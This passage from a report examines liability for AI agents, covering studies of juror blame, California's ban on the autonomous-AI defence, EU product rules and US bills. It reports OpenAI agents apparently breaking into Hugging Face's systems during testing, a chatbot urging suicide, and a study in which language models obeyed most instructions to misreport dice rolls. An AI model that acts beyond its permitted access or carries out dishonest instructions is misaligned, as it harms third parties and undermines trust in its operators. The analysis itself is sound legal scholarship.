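Responding to California's lawsuit in the press, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" (Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Misaligned activity is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, so Pusateri was locating the problem in the models. OpenAI also objected that the state was singling it out for a problem that "every major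 AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

This objection could help OpenAI if a court compares its precautions with those other developers normally take. It could also hurt OpenAI, because the company should have expected a problem that every major developer faces.

OpenAI is not known to have argued in court that the models acted by themselves. Its reported replies to LASST and California are statements to journalists, and it did not deny responsibility on that ground in either. It may never need that argument against LASST, because hacking laws generally require intent and OpenAI could say that no one at the company meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. This defense is narrower than blaming the models, but it also relies on the fact that no human directed them. It would be less useful against California, whose claims concern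 how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them.

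## How a description changes whom people blame and credit

OpenAI, the groups suing it and California's attorney general described the same AI agents differently. Whether a description helps the speaker depends on how jurors, customers and the public respond to it. Researchers have tested these responses mostly by giving people short invented stories and asking them to divide up fault, credit or money.

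### Fault that jurors gave to an AI system

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and answered alone online, whereas real jurors discuss a case together. Before starting, participants learned that someone is legally at fault only if they were careless, the harm would probably not have happened without that carelessness, and the harm was foreseeable.

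Each participant judged two of four cases. In one, an author emailed his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The company behind the system used the upload as training data, strangers got the system to reproduce long passages, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. In another, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and the system deleted the records of a neighbour who shared the server. The other two involved a faked kidnapping call and a friend's weight-loss advice.

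Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. Nearly 40 per cent of the answers about the manuscript and the deleted records put some blame on the AI. The figure was 16 per cent for the kidnapping call and 10 per cent for the weight-loss advice, where nothing showed that the AI had caused the harm.

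One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the records and declined to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A defendant who uses the autonomous-AI defence wants jurors to reason this way. Another participant gave the AI 35 per cent of the fault but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

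Participants who saw AI as more humanlike blamed it hardly more than others did. At the end of the study, they rated how well the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and how much these systems feel pain and pleasure. The correlation with how much they had blamed the AI was only 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. People can evidently blame a machine without believing that it has feelings, since two-thirds of the participants gave the lowest rating on both questions about feelings. But the ratings were of AI systems the participants use, and some participants may have found the one that deleted the records unusually humanlike.

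### Who pays for the AI's share

The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 answers that had assigned fault to the AI (73 per cent), some of its share went to the victim or the user. Some of this is arithmetic, because scaling up the remaining percentages to make 100 raises everyone's share. But in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent), the victim or the user received more fault than scaling alone would have given them.

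Three participants first gave the same answer in the manuscript case: 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. They then redistributed the AI's 15 per cent in different ways. The table applies their answers to the author's $100,000 loss, assuming he bears his own share and each defendant pays only theirs. The first row shows what would happen if the AI kept its share but could not pay it.

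| What happens to the AI's 15 per cent | Author / company / editor | Author is owed | Author gets if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays with the AI | 10 / 40 / 35 | $75,000 | $40,000 |
| The company takes all of it | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| The author and the editor take more, and the company less | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

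In the last row, the author's share has risen by the 15 per cent that the juror first gave the AI. He is owed no more than if the AI had kept its share of the fault and had no money to pay for it. The company owes $30,000, which is $25,000 less than if it had taken on the AI's share and $10,000 less than under the juror's original answer.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making any company or user who was careless with generative AI liable for everything the victim is owed, in case the other defendant cannot pay. In the last row, the author could then collect $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. The rule would not restore the $15,000 the author lost when the juror assigned him more of the fault.

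The 73 per cent figure probably overstates the problem. It assumes that all of the AI's fault belongs to the company, a position the researchers use for comparison without fully endorsing. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, in which the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so it made sense to move the fault elsewhere. Some participants may also simply have changed their minds when they saw a case again.

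In a final round, participants saw how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned of rules with a cut-off, such as one that gives victims nothing if they bear half the fault or more. Only 10 of 258 answers under such rules crossed the cut-off. One juror reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save his compensation, but gave the same reasons as before.

### An AI-made portrait

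Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI, so they could not test whether an agent description makes people blame it more. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared different descriptions in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, a study inspired by a real sale. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated portrait, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's had advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". But the Paris art collective Obvious, which received all the money, had selected and printed the picture, apparently after lightly adapting code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer.

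About 320 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read about a similar artwork. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others that the AI was itself an artist. The agent description led people to hold the AI and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less responsible. It also led them to give the artist a smaller share of $400,000 in sale proceeds or fines, and the technologist a larger one. Judging from the reported statistics, these shifts were moderate, at roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations.

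The description had a similar effect whether the picture sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. An artist could therefore gain by switching, calling the AI a tool when claiming the proceeds and an agent when facing the fine. Describing the AI as an agent gives the technologist a larger share of both the money and the fine. A company like Anthropic, which credited its own agents with finding an enzyme system, is in a position closer to the technologist's than the artist's.

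In the agent version of the experiment, the AI both acted more independently and sounded more human, so Epstein and colleagues could not tell which difference changed people's judgements.

### Blame for the company behind the AI

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) asked 122 students at the University of South Carolina to read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and led to a death. Two versions of the story described the same events and differed in little besides the grammar. In one, the chatbot "made an error", and in the other, it generated a recommendation after a company had designed it to give advice. Students rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

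The average responsibility ratings barely differed. The company scored 72 under the agent wording and 69 under the tool wording, while the AI scored 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility, and that it increased the AI's responsibility among students with little experience of AI. The company's average was in fact slightly higher under the agent wording. Both findings come from a statistical model that takes experience into account, and both are barely statistically significant. Both versions also ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have led participants to blame the company whichever wording they read.

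This is weak evidence that a company can escape blame by changing the verbs it uses to describe its AI. Students gave the company the highest average rating under both wordings, well above the ratings for the AI and for the patients who had followed its advice.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports a similar tendency to hold developers responsible. Participants saw the developer as a cause of the harm even when they thought the AI had played the leading part. When the researchers added a developer to a story about a user and an AI system, participants rated the user as less of a cause but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. They judged a developer who had ignored test results for profit much like one who had run no tests.

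Results for cars are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes, and a 2021 experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more. As in the first experiment, the Benavides jury put most of the fault on the human driver, though it was judging Tesla rather than its software.

### Less credit, but no less blame

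People who use generative AI face a different problem from the companies that build it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that a person earns credit for a good result through effort, talent or sacrifice, but can deserve blame for a bad one just by being careless. A student who submits an essay written by ChatGPT may therefore deserve little praise if it is good, but full blame if it libels someone. They also warn of "achievement gaps", in which useful work gets done but nobody can claim it as an achievement.

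In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public agrees with this philosophical argument. They surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, a fictional blogger. Depending on the version, Robin wrote a post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. In every version, Robin only skimmed the post before publishing it. The post turned out to contain either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

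| Country | Change in credit when Robin used a standard model | Change in blame when Robin used a standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Down 19 points | Up 11 points |
| United States | Down 25 points | Up 5 points, not statistically significant |
| China | Down 12 points | Down 3 points, not statistically significant |

The table leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the data from the group meant to judge Robin without AI. In all four countries, people gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. But 50 points of credit may not mean the same as 50 points of blame, so the changes within each column are better evidence. The researchers also excluded many participants who misunderstood the story, including 150 of the original 640 in Britain.

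Participants gave Robin about as much credit for using the model trained on Robin's own writing as for writing by hand, and some explained that the post still drew on Robin's work. Saying "I used a tool" is therefore a poor way to get credit unless the speaker can also point to something of their own in the result. The US Copyright Office asks something similar of artists, although the survey measured opinions about a blog post, not legal rights.

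Like patent applicants, people who fear losing credit have a reason to keep quiet about using AI.

### When customers forgive an algorithm

A company that makes a harmful mistake may be better off if software caused it. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran eight experiments in which people read about a company's error that was attributed to either an algorithm or an employee. In one, 251 people read that a mistake at Fiat Chrysler had led to a dangerous cruise-control defect. On average, they rated the brand higher when an algorithm had made the mistake (4.59) than when employees had (4.17). They also held the algorithm less responsible than the employees, apparently because they saw it as less able to think and plan.

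The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the algorithm a name. They told 372 people that an investment firm had lost its customers' money, then invited them to donate part of a possible $5 bonus to a food charity through the firm.

| Who made the mistake | Opinion of the firm | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| A financial algorithm | 4.25 | $2.05 |
| A financial algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | $1.60 |
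| A financial manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |

Mistakes by Charles, a humanlike machine, damaged the firm almost as much as a human manager's did. This counts against the autonomous-AI defence. Customers seem to treat a humanlike machine more like an employee, whose mistakes reflect on the employer.

In another experiment, 310 people read that Twitter had mistakenly shown users offensive posts. The company lost its advantage when the story described the software as "machine learning" that learns from past data. Srinivasan and Abi think this description made the software seem more human, but participants did not rate it as significantly more human. The result may matter more now than in 2021, because nearly everything companies sell as AI learns from data. Customers may no longer be as forgiving as they once were of a plain "algorithm".

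The type of task also mattered. When a university wrongly rejected Asian American applicants, people thought better of the university if an algorithm, rather than employees, had mishandled test scores. But they thought worse of it if an algorithm, rather than employees, had misjudged personality traits such as kindness and courage. Srinivasan and Abi also report that people are less forgiving when the algorithm deals with customers directly, so a company in Air Canada's position would be unwise to expect forgiveness.

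### Leaving the dishonesty to the machine

How people instruct a machine can also affect how honestly they behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments, starting with a game in which participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, but reporting a six every time would earn 60.

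The researchers divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others left the reporting to a simple program:

- Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest.
- Among those who wrote a rule for each possible roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports.
- Among those who chose example data to train the program, about half chose honest examples.
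- Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

The researchers think this happens because people cheat more readily when they do not have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has plainly asked for a false report, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The 15 per cent figure reflects a slightly strict standard, because the researchers counted any setting below full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But they found nearly the same pattern in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

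When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from human assistants as from AI. In a tax game, they asked AI to declare 83 per cent of their income on average and human assistants to declare 85 per cent. The results therefore do not show that people generally ask machines to do things they would not ask of another person.

Human and AI assistants differed much more. Human assistants obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. In the dice game, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent of such instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the figures may not apply to current systems. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions prevented the most cheating.

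The person who set the dial to profit could truthfully say that nobody told the program to report a false six, much as OpenAI said of the attack on Hugging Face. But the lack of a direct order doesn't show how much the person who set the goal contributed to the result, and many people who chose profit probably did want the extra money.

Other people may not object to delegation itself. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people were about as generous to a partner who had chosen to let a language model decide as to one whose decision the model had taken over at random, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of prosocial behaviour. This suggests that choosing to delegate did not reduce people's goodwill towards the partner, although the comparison did not involve an AI system that had injured someone.

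### Who can expect to gain

Based on the experiments, a company that sells to the public has little reason to blame its AI after a mistake. People readily hold the company responsible even when they see the AI as an agent, and giving the AI a humanlike name can hurt the company's reputation. The same name may attract customers before anything goes wrong, so a marketing department can have good reasons to choose a name that the company later regrets.

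A defendant in court has more to gain if there is a user or a victim to share the blame. If a lawyer persuades jurors that the AI acted by itself, and the judge then tells them that the AI cannot bear fault, Nguyen and colleagues' evidence suggests that some jurors might transfer its share to the victim or the user. The saving could be large in an individual case, but only 26 of the 389 valid answers, or about 7 per cent, both blamed the AI and then moved extra fault in that way. Nobody has yet tested whether the lawyer's description would make such answers more common, or whether jurors would still give them after discussing the case in a group of 12.

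The loss of credit is more widespread. Average ratings fell by 12 to 25 points out of 100, which could easily matter to writers and artists whose income depends on reputation. They gain most from describing the AI as a tool and emphasising their own part in the work. Obvious did the opposite and still sold its portrait for far more than expected. Buyers may have paid for the novelty of a machine artist even if the public would have given the human artists less of the money.

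No participant in these experiments saw a speaker use both descriptions, so the results don't show whether audiences punish a switch when they notice it. Switching is safer when the two audiences never compare what they heard, but in a lawsuit the other side has a strong reason to point out the switch.

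## Legal rules that limit the switch

Since January 2026, defendants in California have not been able to escape liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm by itself. The law that bans this defence is only a few sentences long and still allows most other arguments, including that the AI was only a tool. Plaintiffs who want to dispute that description have to rely on older rules about evidence, advertising and consistency in court.

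### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers systems with any level of autonomy, so the ban applies equally to developers of simple software and AI agents.

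Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable. They can raise any other affirmative defence, which is a reason they aren't liable even if the plaintiff's allegations are true, such as a missed deadline for suing. They can also blame another "person or entity", which presumably excludes the AI itself but includes the user and the victim. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI gave its share of the fault to the user and the victim, and a Californian defendant can still ask for that.

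Two groups that campaign for children's safety, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, sponsored the bill. The institute's letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), argued that a successful autonomous-AI defence would leave victims with nothing, because AI has no bank account or liability insurance, and would give developers less reason to be careful. It compared the defendant to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog.

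The letter's examples included Air Canada's chatbot and the company Glimpse AI. After one of Glimpse AI's chatbots urged a user to die by suicide, the company refused to restrict such conversations, saying this would be "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts". Although Glimpse AI was explaining a business decision rather than defending a lawsuit, it was describing its chatbot as an agent to avoid a responsibility.

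California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with the defence. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called it a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have tried in California and that would probably fail. The law's main practical benefit may therefore be to save time. The institute expected the law to prevent years of motions and appeals over a question whose answer it considered obvious.

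The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce understood the wish to stop companies from absolving themselves, but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. A developer might need such evidence to show, for example, that a customer had switched off a safety feature. TechNet also warned of strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, complained that legislators were restricting defenses before anyone had worked out when plaintiffs could sue.

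The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the grounds for liability, and plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case. The fear about evidence was more reasonable, because the bill contained only the ban until the Senate added the paragraph that preserves other defences. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, this removed the opposition, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

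### Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable

The added paragraph protects an argument that sounds much like the banned one. A company may not tell a California jury that its agent deleted a customer's records by itself, but it may argue that no careful company could have foreseen the deletion. The Assembly committee had quoted a colleague's view that an earlier version of the bill would rule out the argument that an AI had "acted unforeseeably". A court would probably give that view little weight now that the law expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability.

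The permitted argument is harder to win because jurors will examine the company's own conduct, including what its tests found, whether similar incidents had already happened and what permissions it gave the agent. Harm usually counts as foreseeable if the company could have foreseen its general kind. A company that lets an agent delete files can expect that it may one day delete the wrong ones, even if nobody can explain why it chose those files. A high degree of technical autonomy can even count against the company, since a developer that sells an agent for its ability to work out how to reach a goal should expect it to sometimes act in ways nobody planned.

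A defendant is most likely to succeed in arguing that it could not have foreseen a harm when that kind of harm is new. Suppose an agent with access only to a calendar finds an unknown flaw in the calendar software and shuts down a hospital's telephones. The first developer sued over such an incident might persuade a jury with this argument, but the next would struggle, particularly if the first incident had been in the news.

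The ban's effect on arguments about causation is less clear. In negligence cases, an extraordinary act by someone else can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury. A developer might describe its AI's behaviour as such an act. This treats the AI as a separate actor, which the ban is meant to prevent, but the law also allows evidence about causation. No court is known to have decided which causation arguments the ban rules out. The court hearing the nonprofit LASST's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, in which LASST cites the ban, may be one of the first to do so.

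Other states have narrower bans. Under a 2024 Utah law, a business cannot excuse a breach of the state's consumer protection laws by saying that generative AI made the misleading statement or carried out the act. Connecticut's ban covers employers who face discrimination claims. Like California's, these laws restrict only the description of AI as an agent. They do not stop a carmaker from blaming the driver or a software vendor from saying that its customers made the decisions.

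### Taking inconsistent positions

Lawyers who notice a switch may think first of judicial estoppel, which stops a party from winning with one position and then taking the opposite one in a later case. The US Supreme Court applied it in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). The two states had settled a lobster fishing dispute in the 1970s by agreeing that their boundary followed the middle of a river's main channel. New Hampshire later claimed the river all the way to the Maine shore, and the Court dismissed the claim.

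Judges applying the rule ask whether the two positions are clearly inconsistent, whether a court accepted the earlier one, and whether the party would gain an unfair advantage by changing it. California courts also consider whether the earlier position was an honest mistake, and they extend the rule to some official hearings outside the courts. The rule does not cover advertisements or press releases, because no court has accepted them.

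The rule could still matter to companies that appear in court often. If Workday persuaded Judge Lin that employers made every decision about applicants, and then told another court that its software had made those decisions, it would risk estoppel. Having advertised that its software moved candidates forward automatically would not create that risk by itself.

Within a single case, a defendant has more freedom. The American federal rules let parties plead inconsistent defences, partly because they often do not know all the facts at the start. A vendor can say that its program did not choose among applicants and that, if it did, it chose fairly. Its lawyers still need a reasonable basis for each factual claim, and an engineer who testifies under oath has to give one account of what the program does.

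Advertisements are most useful as evidence. Courts often exclude statements made outside court, but a plaintiff can generally use the defendant's own statements against it. That is why the Benavides jury heard Musk's remarks and how Workday's website helped Mobley at an early stage of the case. The company can reply that the advertisement was loosely worded or described another version of the product. The earlier statement hurts the company's defense but is not binding, because jurors decide which account to believe.

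Under deception law, a regulator can compare an advertisement directly with the product, so it does not need a second statement from the company. In the FTC's test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A later court filing can still help the FTC, because a company that truthfully tells a judge its software does very little may have admitted that its advertising promised too much.

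### A vendor whose software "decides"

Suppose a vendor advertises software that "decides home insurance claims in seconds", and a California insurer buys it. A homeowner files a claim for a burst pipe. The software puts her claim in a folder marked "refuse", and she receives a rejection letter the same evening. She sues both companies. The vendor tells the court that its software only sorts files and that the insurer's staff make the decisions.

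| Rule | Effect on the vendor |
|---|---|
| California's ban | None, because the vendor is not blaming the software but denying that it did much |
| Judicial estoppel | None, because the vendor made its earlier claim to customers and no court accepted it |
| Alternative pleading | Helps the vendor, which can add that the refusal was correct anyway |
| Evidence of a party's own statements | Lets the homeowner show the advertisement to the jury, though the vendor can explain it |
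| Deception law | Exposes the vendor to action by a regulator or the insurer if the software really only sorts files |

The homeowner's strongest evidence is the advertisement, but she also needs to know how the insurer used the software. Suppose the insurer's records show that the software put 4,000 claims in the "refuse" folder in March and that staff opened 30 of them. No employee considered the other 3,970 claims before the insurer rejected them. The software did sort files, but its sorting decided those claims, so the vendor's statement that the insurer's staff made the decisions would be false.

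If staff had instead opened all 4,000 files and paid 900 of the claims, the vendor's account in court would be fair and the advertisement would be misleading. That would help the homeowner less, because she never bought the software or relied on the advertisement. A deception claim would more naturally belong to the insurer, though its contract might exclude promises made in advertising.

Estoppel would become relevant if the vendor had previously sued the insurer for unpaid fees under a contract that set a fee for each claim the software decided without staff. If the vendor had won $2 million by proving that the software decided thousands of claims, it would now be asking a second court to find that the software did not decide claims. A judge could hold the vendor to its first account, provided that both cases concerned the same version of the software, used in the same way.

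### Liability under either description

Some rules make companies pay whether a court thinks of the AI as an agent or a tool. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and did not order them. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship flooded a dry dock by turning the wheels that controlled its water valves. Nobody had told him to, but the government had to pay the dock's owner because damage by crew members coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there.

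By analogy, a court might hold that break-ins are a characteristic risk of testing AI agents on hacking tasks. The analogy has a weak point, because vicarious liability normally requires a wrong committed by a person, and software is not a person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wondered whether the owner of a "rogue" AI would argue that the AI had acted outside the scope of its duties. Chesterman identified the same problem with applying agency law to highly autonomous systems.

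A plaintiff can avoid both difficulties by basing the claim on an employee's carelessness. If an engineer gives an agent far more access than it needs, the company is vicariously liable for the engineer's carelessness, whether the agent is more like an employee or a tool. But the plaintiff must identify something an employee did wrong, which is hard when the company holds all the records.

#### The European Union's product rules

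The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985.

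Calling an AI system an autonomous agent does little to help its manufacturer under these rules. According to the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Courts can also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if the victim shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

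Blaming the user also saves the manufacturer less under the European rule. If a defect and someone else's carelessness together injure a third person, the manufacturer owes that person full compensation and has to recover the other party's share itself. In the Benavides case, the driver's share of the fault relieved Tesla of about $86 million. Under the European rule, a manufacturer could not deduct that share from what it owed the victims, although European courts usually award much smaller sums. The manufacturer could still pay less if the victims had been careless.

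Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles unforeseeability. They can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence. The test is what was knowable, so a developer could not rely on its failure to read published research about its kind of system.

The directive mainly covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, and only individuals can claim compensation. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost money on air fares, Mobley, who alleges discrimination, or a company such as Hugging Face after an intrusion.

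The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some fault-based claims easier to prove. For example, if a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore depend largely on each country's law of fault.

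American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Character Technologies, for example, argued that its chatbot app was a service. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, have introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Under the bill, deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system (Senate Judiciary Committee, *One Pager AI LEAD Act*).

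### Hacking that nobody intended

How an AI is described can still decide a case when the law requires intent. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon invoked against Perplexity, even recklessly causing damage is an offence only if the access itself was intentional.

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to find out what a wholesaler charges other customers, expecting it to read public websites, and the agent breaks into the wholesaler's database. If the court treats the agent as the one who broke in, nobody can be prosecuted, because the agent is not a person. If the court treats the agent as the owner's tool, there is a person to prosecute, but she did not intend the break-in. If she had told the agent to hack the database, treating it as her tool would make her guilty, because someone who deliberately uses an instrument to commit a crime is guilty of that crime.

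Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston went further. He fears that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

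Weil's warning fits criminal law better than civil law. Ohm told the senators that companies could be held liable for AI agents under state law on negligence and other civil wrongs, and under the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. California's suit against OpenAI similarly relies on public nuisance and misleading statements. But negligence law has a gap too, because hacking often costs its victims money without injuring anyone or damaging their property, and American courts frequently refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

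Despite California's ban on the autonomous-AI defence, a company can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved intent. Without claiming that the AI acted by itself, it can say that none of its staff meant to enter a computer. The Assembly committee noticed the same difficulty with fraud, defamation and discrimination, where a plaintiff may also have to prove what somebody knew or meant.

The committee cited an essay by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who call AI systems "risky agents without intentions". Ayres and Balkin suggest that courts could presume that an AI intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or could judge the people behind it by what a reasonable person would have done. The first approach would use the agent description to make companies liable. The second would make the description largely unnecessary, but legislators would have to change the definitions of crimes such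 as hacking.

### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

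This policy works only if courts would hold developers liable, which is uncertain. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish how careful developers must be or who pays for damage caused by rogue agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

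Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to amend the hacking law with their AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley told the hearing that AI agents are "a product" and that people who make one recklessly should answer for the damage. He used the tool description to hold developers responsible, whereas Tesla had used it to hold a driver responsible.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a US senator's bill would make operators criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

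The words "should have known" would let a prosecutor rely on what a careful developer would have realised, instead of having to prove intent. This is open to objection, because criminal law usually requires more than carelessness for a prison sentence. The wording would also make advertising riskier, since a developer that promoted its model's skill at finding security flaws would struggle to claim later that it had no reason to expect hacking.

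Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) would go further in civil cases. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If an agent damaged a company's servers, the company would not have to reconstruct the developer's safety testing, and the developer would gain little by proving that it had not expected the agent's behaviour.

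The argument for this is that a third party never chose the AI system and cannot inspect it, but a developer controls only part of what happens, because customers give an agent its instructions and access. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended a narrower approach. He would reserve strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents, and let consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law for other losses. The strict liability part of his proposal would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which is not known to have injured anyone.

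| Approach | Who could be liable | What a plaintiff or prosecutor must show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Whoever breached it | Intent for hacking; usually carelessness for negligence | In force, with few rulings on AI agents |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers | Knowledge of the risk for operators; poor safeguards and actual or expected knowledge for developers | Announced on 1 October; not law |
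| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developers | That the AI caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft released on 7 October; not law |

Accounts differ on how far the senators' bill has progressed. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) describes it as introduced, but Hawley calls it announced in his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan's bill is only a discussion draft. On 2 December, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

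## Effects on accountability and on oversight of AI agents

Gabriel Weil fears that an AI agent might do harm for which nobody is responsible. This fear is older than today's AI agents, and writers on technology have described three ways accountability can fail. Nobody may have had enough control over the machine to deserve the blame, a person with little control may take the blame for others, or the person in control may blame the machine.

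### Three accounts of lost responsibility

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among different actions. With ordinary products, the operating instructions, whether written or implied, determine who has control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

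Machines that learn disrupt this division because they change after they leave the factory. Matthias describes an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. A machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors, so the wait need not be a fault in the product. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame anyone, and calls this a responsibility gap.

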